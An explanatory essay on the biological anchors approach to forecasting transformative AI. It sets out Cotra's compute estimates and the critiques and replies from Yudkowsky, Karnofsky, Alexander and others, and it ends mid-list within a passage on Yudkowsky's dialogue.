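# Critiques of the biological anchors approach to AI timelines, and the replies

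## How the 2020 report turns biology into a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts when a very powerful kind of AI might become affordable to build. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain does, and then estimated the year in which somebody could pay for that much. Her median estimate was around 2050. For several years, many arguments about AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) started from her model, including those of people who thought it was wrong.

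The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra gave a more exact definition in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an episode of Daniel Filan's interview podcast AXRP. She counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. The definition leaves open what the software looks like and whether it is one program or many. Open Philanthropy wanted a definition that let it discuss consequences without first settling whether a machine has feelings.

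Open Philanthropy wanted a date to help it choose grants. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the organisation, had put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, and it was already acting on that guess. Cotra told Filan that what mattered for grants was whether anyone could make a good case for a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to fund research on current AI methods and talk to the people then building AI. If TAI was at least 40 years off, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would look better.

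She released the draft in September 2020 with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### The units and the plan

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, as distinct from the FLOP/s needed to run it afterwards. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. The quantities in Bio Anchors are so large and uncertain that people discuss them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^33 FLOP is between nine and ten orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

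Earlier forecasters had also used the brain to predict when AI would arrive. Cotra mentions forecasts from the 1990s, which she associates with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, of when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. She thinks they came out too early because they left out the computation needed to find the right program for such a computer to run. In modern machine learning that search is called training, and it takes vastly more computation than running the resulting program. Bio Anchors is mostly an attempt to estimate how much computation training would take.

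The model has four steps:

1. Estimate the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement each year for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
3. Project how many FLOP a single project could afford each year, given chip prices and budgets.
4. Find the year in which the falling requirement meets the rising budget.

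For the first step, Cotra uses a probability distribution over the requirement rather than a single number, so the fourth step gives a probability for each year.

### From a brain to three training runs

The starting figure is the computing power of the human brain, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated in a separate report. In brief, he reasons from synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. That gives a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Processes inside the nerve cells could add to this, but there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so each cell would have to do a thousand times as much computation as a synapse before these processes dominated. Cotra told Filan that she considers the brain's computing power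 the most important parameter in the model because it enters every anchor.

A model could transform the economy despite having gaps that no human worker has, which might reduce the computation it needs by one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (cameras compare poorly with eyes), so Cotra added a couple of orders of magnitude. The net result is a model ten times larger than the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words.

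Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network that training sets. Networks in 2020 used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and a network working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives a model of 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a brain.

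More parameters need more training data, and here she used a formula with an empirical scaling rule inside it:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. The bracketed term is the number of data points needed to train the model. In the report, α is about 0.8, and a worked example uses 1,700 for K. With 3×10^14 parameters, the bracketed term is about 6.5×10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

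That leaves H, the horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process before it is clear whether a change to it helped. This sets the size of a data point. A model that predicts the next word of a text can be scored immediately, while one that plays the computer game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match first. In the extreme case, an animal under natural selection produces one result per lifetime, which is whether it reproduced. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

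Processing a one-second data point takes 10^16 FLOP, so processing 6.5×10^14 of them takes 6.5×10^30 FLOP. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), rounds this to H × 10^30, where H is the horizon in seconds. Cotra split the possible horizons into three bands, each covering three orders of magnitude. The short band starts at one second, the medium band at 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) and the long band at a million seconds (about 12 days). With those starting points, Alexander's formula gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP for the three neural-network anchors, the figures that many later discussions use.

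These figures are on the low side, because the middle of each band is about 30 times longer than its start. The midpoints are 32 seconds, just under nine hours, and about a year. Cotra's own medians, which come from distributions over all the factors, are therefore higher, at about 10^31, 3×10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The other anchors use biology more directly. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the time an infant takes to become an adult at peak productivity. The product is 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-3. She did not believe that machines learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a StarCraft program from the AI company DeepMind, had played for 10,000 lifetimes. So she moved the median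 up by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP. She described the size of that shift as somewhat arbitrary.

The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate. It assumes that training has to repeat all the work that natural selection did between the first nerve cells and modern humans. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. For the average ancestor, Cotra took something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10^4 FLOP/s, and she assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP every second, and 10^41 over the whole period. A worm can stand in for the average ancestor because worms are so numerous that, on her figures, the nematodes alive today perform more computation than all living humans.

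The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and assumes a horizon of between one and 32 years, but takes the number of parameters from the bytes of information in human DNA, about 7.5×10^8. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through brains directly, and perhaps researchers can do something similar. The median estimate is 3×10^33 FLOP. Cotra was doubtful because such a model would do millions of FLOP per parameter, while ordinary networks do at most a hundred, and nobody was building anything like it.

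She then made one correction to all six. If a run the size of AlphaStar's (10^23 FLOP, costing around $1 million) were enough to train TAI, some company would surely have done so already. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and discounted requirements between 10^23 and 10^27, with the largest discounts on the lowest. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the rest. The lifetime anchor's median rose to 10^28 FLOP.

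| Anchor | What it rests on | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s; as many parameters as bytes of DNA | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback within hours or days | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
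| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s; feedback within months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first nerve cells | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement above the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that requires the most computation. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor or less computation would suffice, partly because AlphaStar could play StarCraft well after less computation than the worms in her evolution estimate perform in a second. She put the probability at 80% for the long-horizon anchor or less, and called that anchor a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, though perhaps not to seconds. If TAI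 requires more computation than the evolution anchor, the model assumes it won't arrive this century.

Cotra told Filan that this weighting was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she tried giving all six anchors equal weight, the median date hardly moved, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal. Open Philanthropy cared most about that part of the distribution.

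### From FLOP to a year

The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and the combined distribution for the computation required spans about 22. That spread would be useless for forecasting if the amount of computation people could afford grew slowly. In Bio Anchors it grows quickly because Cotra assumed three simultaneous exponential trends, each of which eventually hits a ceiling. *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes all three.

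Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years. She started from a study of image classifiers, in which the halving took 16 months, and chose a slower rate because TAI is a harder target than image recognition. The total possible reduction depends on the anchor.

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The improvement levels off after roughly six orders of magnitude, at 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

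Willingness to spend, the most that any project would pay for one training run in a given year, reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until it hits a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra justified that ceiling by the cost of past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

One percent of American GDP was about $210 billion in 2020, and 80 years of growth at 3% would bring it to a little over $2 trillion. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that would buy about 2×10^36 FLOP in 2100. Under these ceilings, more spending and better chips alone would not provide enough compute this century to reach the median of the long-horizon anchor, let alone the evolution anchor. Better algorithms would also have to reduce the compute required.

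Cotra's inputs give a 10% chance that the computation for TAI is affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100, according to Epoch AI's later review of timeline forecasts. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled her own rounded version as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

These dates estimate when somebody could afford to train TAI. The model covers one route to TAI, in which a project trains a single large model and people then run many copies of it. Cotra used the year the training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year TAI arrives, but told Filan it could be wrong in either direction. TAI could come earlier if a collection of cheaper, specialised systems transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if suitable training data or simulated environments were still lacking when the money was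 available. Filan also asked whether a run of that size might take decades to finish. Cotra thought it probably wouldn't for the low and middle anchors, because a training run can process much of its data in parallel, but she was less sure about the highest ones. Her overall distribution was somewhat wider than the model's.

### A formula for rough checks

The full model is a Python notebook and a spreadsheet, but its core fits on one line:

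year = 2020 + (log10 of FLOP needed − log10 of FLOP available in 2020) / g

Here g is the yearly growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so lowering the compute requirement has the same effect in the formula as raising the compute budget by the same factor.

The medium-horizon anchor is roughly 10^33 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 3×10^23, or about 10^23.5, which leaves 9.5 orders of magnitude to cover. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander's look back at the forecast, gives Cotra's expected growth rate as 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. Dividing 9.5 by 0.556 gives about 17 years, and counting from 2020 puts the date at 2037.

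That is 15 years before Cotra's median. About three of those years come from the anchor, since her median for the medium horizon is 3×10^34 FLOP rather than 10^33. Slowing growth accounts for more. In her inputs, effective compute grows more than fivefold a year up to 2025, while budgets rise from a few million dollars to a billion. After that, the three trends together multiply it by about 2.5 a year until spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, and then by about 1.8. A constant factor of 3.6 is a fair average for the 2020s but too fast for later years. With the slower schedule, 3×10^34 FLOP becomes affordable in the mid-to-late 2040s.

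The spread of weight over the anchors accounts for much of what remains. Anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon together have 35% of the weight, but another 35% is on the long horizon, on evolution, or on no anchor at all. Many of those cases run into the ceilings, which puts transformative AI late in the century or never. The probability therefore reaches 50% only when there is enough compute for nearly all the cases in the half that requires the least.

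The formula still shows which inputs matter. At growth of 3.6 times a year, changing the requirement by one order of magnitude moves the date by 1.8 years. Doubling g to 1.1, or growth of about 13 times a year, halves the wait from 17 years to between eight and nine. An error about the brain therefore has to be very large to move the date as much as a moderate error about growth.

### Who objected, and in which direction

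When Cotra spoke to Filan in 2021, most of the criticism she had received was about which anchor to believe. Some people told her that the lifetime anchor would be enough compute, which would put TAI very close, while others told her that nothing less than the evolution anchor would be enough. The critiques published later cover a wider range of issues.

Several critics held that Cotra's date was too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay and expected AI sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept her framework but argued in 2022 that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing written on the subject and the place where all discussion of timelines should begin, but said its compute requirements should be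 substantially lower. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

Another complaint was that the model lacks support, whether its forecast is too early or too late. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, despite the biology, the forecast essentially depends on an assumption that chips will keep getting cheaper. Even Karnofsky, who found Bio Anchors more informative than any other forecast of TAI, conceded in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates make it less reliable.

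The people who thought the date too early mostly criticized the inputs. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that $1 billion for a training run in 2025 is too high and that budgets would not grow so fast afterwards. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whose median forecasts had spending rising and chip prices falling more slowly than hers did. Other reviewers doubted that the neural networks of the early 2020s would scale to general intelligence, however much computation anyone could afford.

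## Whether a brain's computation says anything about an AI's

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, denies that the brain's computation is worth knowing, which people take for granted when they argue about which anchor to believe or how fast budgets will grow. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which a character called Eliezer argues with earlier forecasters and finally with Open Philanthropy, whose lines Yudkowsky made up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can think about as wide a range of things as a person can. The difference between AGI and transformative AI hardly matters for this argument.

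### The argument from resource consumption

The argument has four steps:

1. The amount of a resource that a brain uses is a guide to what an AI will need only if the two use the resource in similar ways.
2. Brains and AIs use computation in very different ways.
3. If the comparison worked in spite of that, it would work for energy too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AGI should arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts.
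4. That is absurd, so the comparison of computation fails as well.

Yudkowsky argues that the comparison "Proves Too Much", because the same reasoning would give a ridiculous date if it used watts instead of FLOP.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at best, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes at most 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with enormous numbers of neurons working at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true. Yudkowsky writes that running a spreadsheet at 100 hertz might take a billion processors, which would be a poor guide to how much computation a spreadsheet needs. Chips are also precise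 where synapses are noisy, and it takes less computation for a precise machine to imitate a noisy one than the reverse. He concludes that people who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with fewer FLOP/s than a brain uses.

Comparing a brain and an AI by FLOP still sounds more sensible than comparing them by watts. Yudkowsky thinks this is only because people know more about energy. They can see that digesting food and pumping ions across cell membranes is nothing like running current through transistors. Nobody knows in similar detail how a brain uses its computation, or how the first AGI will, so nobody can point to a mismatch. Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance doesn't make the comparison valid, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He expects that somebody who learned the details of both would find an equally large difference, so he thinks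 anyone who can foresee this should discount the comparison now.

Step 2 is less secure for neural networks than for AI in general. Researchers took some of their ideas for these networks from the brain, so the two designs aren't independent, and the brain's use of computation may be weak evidence about theirs. Readers also disputed Yudkowsky's supporting claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, who has his own forecasting method, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's physical efficiency matters a great deal for timelines, because people define AGI by parity with the brain, and a brain far from the physical limits would leave room for a lot of further hardware improvement. But he doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software, which is the subject of step 2. A neuron could waste almost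 no energy per operation while the brain as a whole used far more operations than the task needed. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers using far fewer switching operations than the number of spikes a person's brain needs to do the same.

### Hardware, knowledge and the missing graphs

Yudkowsky has another account of what goes wrong, which doesn't depend on watts. He thinks the date of AGI depends on three things:

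- the computing power available, which has grown steadily enough to graph
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to graph
- how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

In symbols, let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the hardware that AGI needs at that state of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

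H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises over time, and so does K, since a field seldom forgets what it has learned. R falls as K rises, so H and R should eventually meet, as Yudkowsky predicts. To predict the year, he would need the actual curves, and he thinks only H is available. A careful estimate of the brain's FLOP/s gives one data point about what evolution needed, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's, so the estimate isn't a point on R. He compares working on such estimates to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because it's easier to see there.

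Yudkowsky also has a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if it were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. In the dialogue, he argues that his estimate might be wrong by three orders of magnitude, but hardware grows so fast that this would shift the date by only ten years. Cotra's defenders can make the same point about her anchors. This defence works if the brain figure is a noisy measurement of R. Yudkowsky objects that the figure measures something else, in which case nobody knows the size or even the direction of the error.

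Cotra's model has an entry for each of the three quantities. It uses the adjusted brain figure for the 2020 requirement, R, and a steady rate of algorithmic progress for the growth of knowledge, so it doesn't leave knowledge out. Yudkowsky disputes whether these two substitutes measure anything, and the brain matters only to the first.

### Testing the 20 watts

Taken literally, the 20-watt forecast was already wrong when it was made, because computers had drawn far more than 20 watts from the beginning. The literal comparison of computing speed has also failed. In his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that a supercomputer in Japan already ran at 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times what Cotra's brain-sized model would need, yet nobody had human-level AI.

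Cotra's remedy was to count the computation used in training, so energy should be counted the same way. The lifetime anchor covers a billion seconds, which at the brain's 20 watts comes to 2×10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $560 of electricity, which is still useless for forecasting when someone could afford to train an AGI. But the raw FLOP figure for the same period was barely above GPT-3's training compute, and Cotra had to raise it a thousandfold. Neither raw number works, so the question is whether correcting the FLOP figure is better justified than correcting the energy figure.

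Karnofsky, replying to Yudkowsky, saw more reason to expect scientists to roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using power. AI has since become capable without getting anywhere near the brain's energy efficiency, which fits his lower expectation for power. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes modern AI as remarkably capable, but reports that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy.

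Energy use isn't the obstacle to AGI either. If a machine as capable as a person drew a thousand times the brain's power, it would use 20 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well under the American minimum wage.

Computation also has a connection with learned ability that energy lacks. When researchers train larger networks of the same design on more data, the errors fall along a smooth curve that they can extend to larger sizes. They call these curves scaling laws. Energy comes into it only because computation needs power, and each generation of chips gets more computation from the same power. In his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the improvement in AI since 2020 really had come from compute and that the scaling laws had mostly held. Anyone who took the 20-watt argument as a reason to ignore computation would have thrown away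 a good guide to the next six years. (Yudkowsky didn't go that far, since available hardware is one of his three quantities.)

He could still answer that what a FLOP can achieve also changes. Alexander cites an estimate from Epoch AI that better algorithms make compute three times as productive each year. At that rate, compute becomes about 700 times as productive over six years, so a fixed number of FLOP produces very different abilities at different dates, much as a fixed number of watts does.

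The larger difficulty is that the scaling curves describe how much neural networks improve with ten times the compute, and a human brain isn't on them. Alexander's 2022 post gives the analogy of a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. Ships are getting bigger, and he notices that the moon travels through space, so he concludes that ships will too once they are as wide as the moon. An AI forecaster is better off than the Victorian, because more computation does make a network more able, whereas making a ship bigger doesn't help it fly. But even if size did help ships fly, the moon's diameter would still be an arbitrary figure to wait for. Scaling laws are likewise good evidence that computation is worth measuring, but no evidence that the brain's total is the amount to look for.

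### Converting brain FLOP into machine FLOP

To compare the brain with neural networks, Cotra had to estimate how well 2020 algorithms used computation relative to a brain. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays an objection to this step from David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on his blog. Alexander had not heard it before and asked whether everyone had missed it. Schneider-Joseph traced it to 2022 or earlier.

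Cotra estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one, though other adjustments reduce the net penalty in the finished model to a factor of ten. Her reference points included how much worse dialysis machines are than kidneys, how much better solar panels are than leaves, and how many FLOP per watt a V100 graphics chip delivers. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these have little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020, so someone using them 20 years earlier or later would have got much the same answer.

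Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress shows why that is a problem. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, it falls by two to three orders of magnitude in 20 years. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had looked at kidneys and leaves and estimated that algorithms were then 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain. At Cotra's rate, the forecaster would have predicted that algorithms would roughly match the brain by 2020. But Cotra used the same sort of evidence to estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were 2.5 orders of magnitude behind. The two forecasts contradict each other, and the reference points give no reason to prefer either. The contradiction gets worse if algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed, as Schneider-Joseph thinks they do.

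If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, a difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude amounts to about four and a half years, which would not by itself invalidate the forecast. The objection also doesn't apply to some of Cotra's inputs. The scaling rule in her training formula came from real networks of the period. She also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, and judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program had about as much as a honeybee and was about as impressive. That comparison does depend on the date, because better algorithms would achieve more with the same computing power. It is also very vague about what the systems and animals are supposed to be impressive at, as Alexander pointed out in 2022.

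This objection is harder to answer than the one about watts. Someone can agree that computation is the right thing to measure and accept Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, yet still have no good way to get from that estimate to R in 2020.

### Averaging the anchors

Some of Cotra's six anchors are easy to mock. Alexander argued against the genome anchor in 2022, observing that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a human's and that most of the human genome deals with things like the proteins in a kidney. Yudkowsky thought no weighting of the anchors could help, because "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

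In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong developed that thought in reply to Alexander, pointing out that people average estimates for two different reasons. One is to reduce noise when two methods ought to give the same answer, such as estimating the benefit of malaria nets from population studies and again by multiplying the number of nets in use by the cases each prevents. The other is to account for not knowing which of several things will happen. Someone forecasting malaria funding without knowing which drug the United Nations will choose would work out the cost for each drug and weight the costs by how likely each choice is.

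Cotra's weighting resembles the drug forecast. She doesn't expect the lifetime and evolution anchors to agree, and she is unsure which of them, if any, is right. The critic accepts this method when a sound process produced the options, as in the drug case, where the possible drugs are known and a forecaster can look up or estimate the cost of each. But if the process that produced the options has no connection with the answer, weighting them only combines irrelevant numbers.

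The critic's illustration is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that combines several guesses. To estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, the critic guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that a sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year selling:

300,000,000 ÷ 5 × 2 ÷ (10 × 2,000) = 6,000

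The critic gives the true number as 60,000. A method like this usually gets closer. Suppose an estimate has five factors, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. On a logarithmic scale, each error is 0.3 orders of magnitude. Because the errors partly cancel, the total is typically √5 times a single error, or 0.67 orders of magnitude. That is a factor of about 4.7 (the critic gives 4.6), compared with 32 if all five errors pointed the same way. The dealership estimate probably did worse because its errors did point the same way. Dealerships seem to have fewer than ten salespeople, sales take longer than two hours, and staff are idle some of the time, all of which raise the true number.

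The figure of 4.7 holds only if every factor is roughly right. If four factors are each off by two times and the fifth is off by a thousand times, the typical total error is a little over a thousand times. Improving the other four guesses would barely reduce that error. And if the fifth factor has nothing to do with the answer, there is no limit to how wrong the result can be.

Cotra had told Filan that she expected considerations outside her model to add substantial error, but less than the uncertainty inside it. The critic's argument is a reason to doubt that the outside error is smaller, because a wide range protects much less against choosing an irrelevant quantity than against guessing badly about a relevant one.

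### Whether the extremes cancel

Alexander had already defended the weights on the anchors in his 2026 post. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the most plausible one, the medium-horizon anchor, near the average. He wrote that using only that anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

Cotra's weights support his claim about the median compute requirement. If one treats each anchor as a single figure, equal weight lies below and above the medium-horizon anchor, so the median falls on it. It stays there if one drops the lifetime and evolution anchors and rescales the rest. Making the evolution anchor a million times higher wouldn't move the median either, because a median doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are.

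Alexander had tried something similar in 2022, when he dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five 20% each. He also changed the assumptions about spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithms, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Those other changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the weights, but the median also hardly moved when Cotra tried equal weights.

The LessWrong critic replies that absurd extremes discredit the process that produced them, even when they cancel out. The critic's example is a government economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%. At the low end of the forecast, the economy disappears because Christ has returned and nobody needs to work. At the high end, it grows by ten million percent because aliens have arrived and shared their technology. The extremes cancel out and 2.5% sounds reasonable, but a prime minister who read the whole forecast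 would probably want a new economist. The critic admits that this is hyperbole. The aliens in the example correspond to the nematodes in Bio Anchors, which account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor and, in the critic's view, have no bearing on how humans evolved.

How far the analogy holds depends on what the anchors have in common. The medium-horizon anchor starts from Carlsmith's separate estimate of the human brain and doesn't use the nematode figures. Cotra treated the evolution anchor as close to an upper bound. Both anchors rely on her judgement and her belief that biology is informative, so a strange result from one is some reason to distrust the other, though not a very strong one. Schneider-Joseph's objection is a better reason, because it applies directly to the anchor that Alexander wants to keep.

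Cancelling between the high and low anchors also helps only with the median. Cotra's equal weights did change the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, because the high anchors contribute almost nothing to those early years and so can't offset the low ones. Alexander left open whether the weighted result came out reasonable because the method worked or by luck.

The median forecast depends heavily on the weight given to the possibility that none of the anchors is enough. Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) concentrates on this possibility. The brain may have some "special sauce", an architecture outside the range of current algorithms that researchers might fail to find even with as much computation as evolution used. Cotra gave this kind of possibility 10%, while Lin thought it was more like 50%. Raising the weight to 50% and shrinking the others in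 proportion lowers the model's chance of affordable transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to about 43%, which puts the median after the end of the century whatever the brain's FLOP/s may be. A commenter who considered even 5% generous told Lin that the disagreement came down to different intuitions. She agreed and said she would like to see more work on estimating the number.

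## Whether the estimate gives an upper bound

A forecaster may be able to name an amount of computation that would be enough for transformative AI without knowing how much the first such system will use. Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors on these grounds in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to Yudkowsky's dialogue. He thinks most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions Cotra didn't make, especially that the first transformative AI will come from the training method she modelled.

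Brute force, which here means training one enormous neural network by trial and error on the hardest tasks people do, is one of the available ways to build transformative AI. The method that needs the least compute therefore can't need more FLOP than brute force does. If somebody can afford the compute for brute force in 2060, somebody can also afford the compute for that method, even if nobody today knows what it is. Cotra wrote that by the time brute force is affordable, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". This makes her estimate a soft upper bound, a level of compute at which (or a date by which) transformative AI is likely but not certain to be possible.

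Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts is a much weaker objection if the estimate is only an upper bound. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that an AI will use as much computation as a brain, but an upper bound is wrong only if the AI needs more.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, contrasts Cotra's model with climate models. As he understands it, climate scientists try to estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combine the estimates into a best guess. Cotra left out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to collect the right training data. Karnofsky also thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy and attract money, data and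 better designs, until some combination of these systems can automate enough of science.

Even so, he thinks the model limits which forecasts a person can reasonably hold:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky gives two reasons for the 2060 row. Cotra projects that by then people will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing. They will also have had 40 years to deal with everything other than compute, roughly the time between the Apple IIe home computer and Karnofsky's post. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks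 a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

At 50%, a soft upper bound is hard to distinguish from a median, and Cotra's own reading of her model has the same ambiguity. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI (TAI) in the very short run, for instance by 2025, because data, testing or regulation could hold up a project that already had enough compute. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long run, for instance by 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path to TAI" by then. Some of her technical advisers concluded that her probabilities were on the low side. Cotra thought these errors roughly cancelled out, and she read the result as "a rough central estimate".

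So Karnofsky's defence covers only some uses of the model. It works for the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2100. Anyone who gives 2050 as the best single guess is using the model to pinpoint a date, and still has to answer Yudkowsky's objection that the brain figure measures the wrong thing.

An upper bound also is not evidence against earlier dates. Karnofsky accepts this, and says that people who expect transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in Bio Anchors for changing their minds. He was writing for readers who assume that transformative AI is not close and that they can ignore the subject.

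### The dilemma in Yudkowsky's dialogue

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his character maintains that biological estimates are predictably too high. He cites a calculation from about 2006, when someone on the internet added up the computation of every brain before modern humans and got roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky recalls thinking the number ridiculous. He hadn't foreseen that researchers would settle on gradient descent, which trains a network by many small corrections and needs far less computation than evolution. But repeating evolution is what people would do if they had no idea how to design a mind, and he expected them to learn something about it. He expected Cotra's figures to prove too high in the same way as people learned more.

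The Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation isn't then at least a soft upper bound, and how a calculation that bounds a quantity could be uninformative about it. Yudkowsky's character replies that the bound assumes the method can produce human intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false (he expected GPT-style models to level off not far beyond GPT-3). The Open Philanthropy character then offers him a choice:

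- Brute force would work at about the estimated cost. Better methods will arrive before anybody can afford it, so the estimate is predictably too high, and it is also a soft upper bound.
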